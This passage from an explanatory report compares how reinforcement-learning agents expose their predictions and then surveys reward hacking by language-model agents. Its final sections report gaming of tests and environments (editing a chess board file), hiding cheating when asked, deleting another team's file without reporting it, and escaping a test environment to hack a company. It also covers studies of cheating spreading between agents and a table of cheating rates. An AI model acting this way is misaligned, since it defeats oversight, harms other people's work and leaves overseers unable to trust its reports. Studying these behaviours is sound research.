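From DFP's predictions, an observer can see that the agent expected to lose health and ammunition and attacked for the kill. A scalar agent would give only the totals. The breakdown is also exact, because DFP computes its choice from these predictions. In another kind of agent, an auxiliary prediction might be accurate without affecting what the agent does.

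How much this helps in practice is less clear. MacGlashan and colleagues split their agents' values so that designers could see such trade-offs, but Dosovitskiy and Koltun did not test whether people could use DFP's predictions to find faults. Designers can use the predictions to explain the last step of the decision, but not why the network expected a kill. The predictions also cover only the quantities the designer chose to measure. In the epidemic task, for example, separate predictions of health and economic damage would both have looked excellent.

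Goal weights can also mislead an observer. Someone who read only the weights that Ellefsen and Torresen evolved might conclude that the character was looking for ammunition, even in the *Doom* level that had none.

Comparing predictions with what happens next is probably the most useful check. If a *CoinRun* agent predicted a coin at the end of every level, the error would show up on the first level with the coin elsewhere. The value estimate of an agent trained on a single reward would reveal the same error, since the coin is the only reward. Separate predictions help more in a game like *Doom*, where a lower total than predicted could come from health, ammunition or kills.

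Researchers can also test what information is present in the internal state of an agent trained on a scalar reward. Jaderberg and colleagues trained simple classifiers to answer 200 yes-or-no questions about the game from the Capture the Flag agent's internal state. On whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the classifier scored 91%, where 50% is chance, compared with 70% for an agent trained by self-play on the default points. The researchers also found a single neuron that was active only when a teammate held the flag. This method requires correct answers from the game engine, and it shows what information the agent has, not which outcome it is pursuing.

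Acting on predictions also carries a risk, because an agent that picks the action with the best predicted result will tend to pick actions whose results it overestimates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats this as related to reward hacking and proves a similar impossibility result for learned models, without the exception for finite lists of policies. DFP's training gives it some protection, because whenever it tries an overrated action, the real outcome becomes a target that lowers the prediction. An agent like Dreamer, which trains inside its own model, can keep exploiting an error until new experience corrects the model.

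### Reward hacking in current AI agents

Language-model agents now show the same behaviour in tasks such as programming, where a program often checks the result. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which models had to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly, but hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, such as by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

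Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures this as an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table includes more figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

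| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates for Google DeepMind's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so training on rewards does not inevitably produce a high rate. The models differ in too many ways to say which part of their training accounts for the gaps, and the test does not compare scalar rewards with separate measurements. Each scenario variant ran only five times, so the small difference between the two GPT models may be due to chance.

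A low rate of cheating in one set of tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Cheating is also hard to count because human inspectors and AI judges can both miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

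Some evidence suggests that cheating carries over from one task to another. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a similar effect without further training, in experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated as well, while 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. On a new problem with no shared work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.
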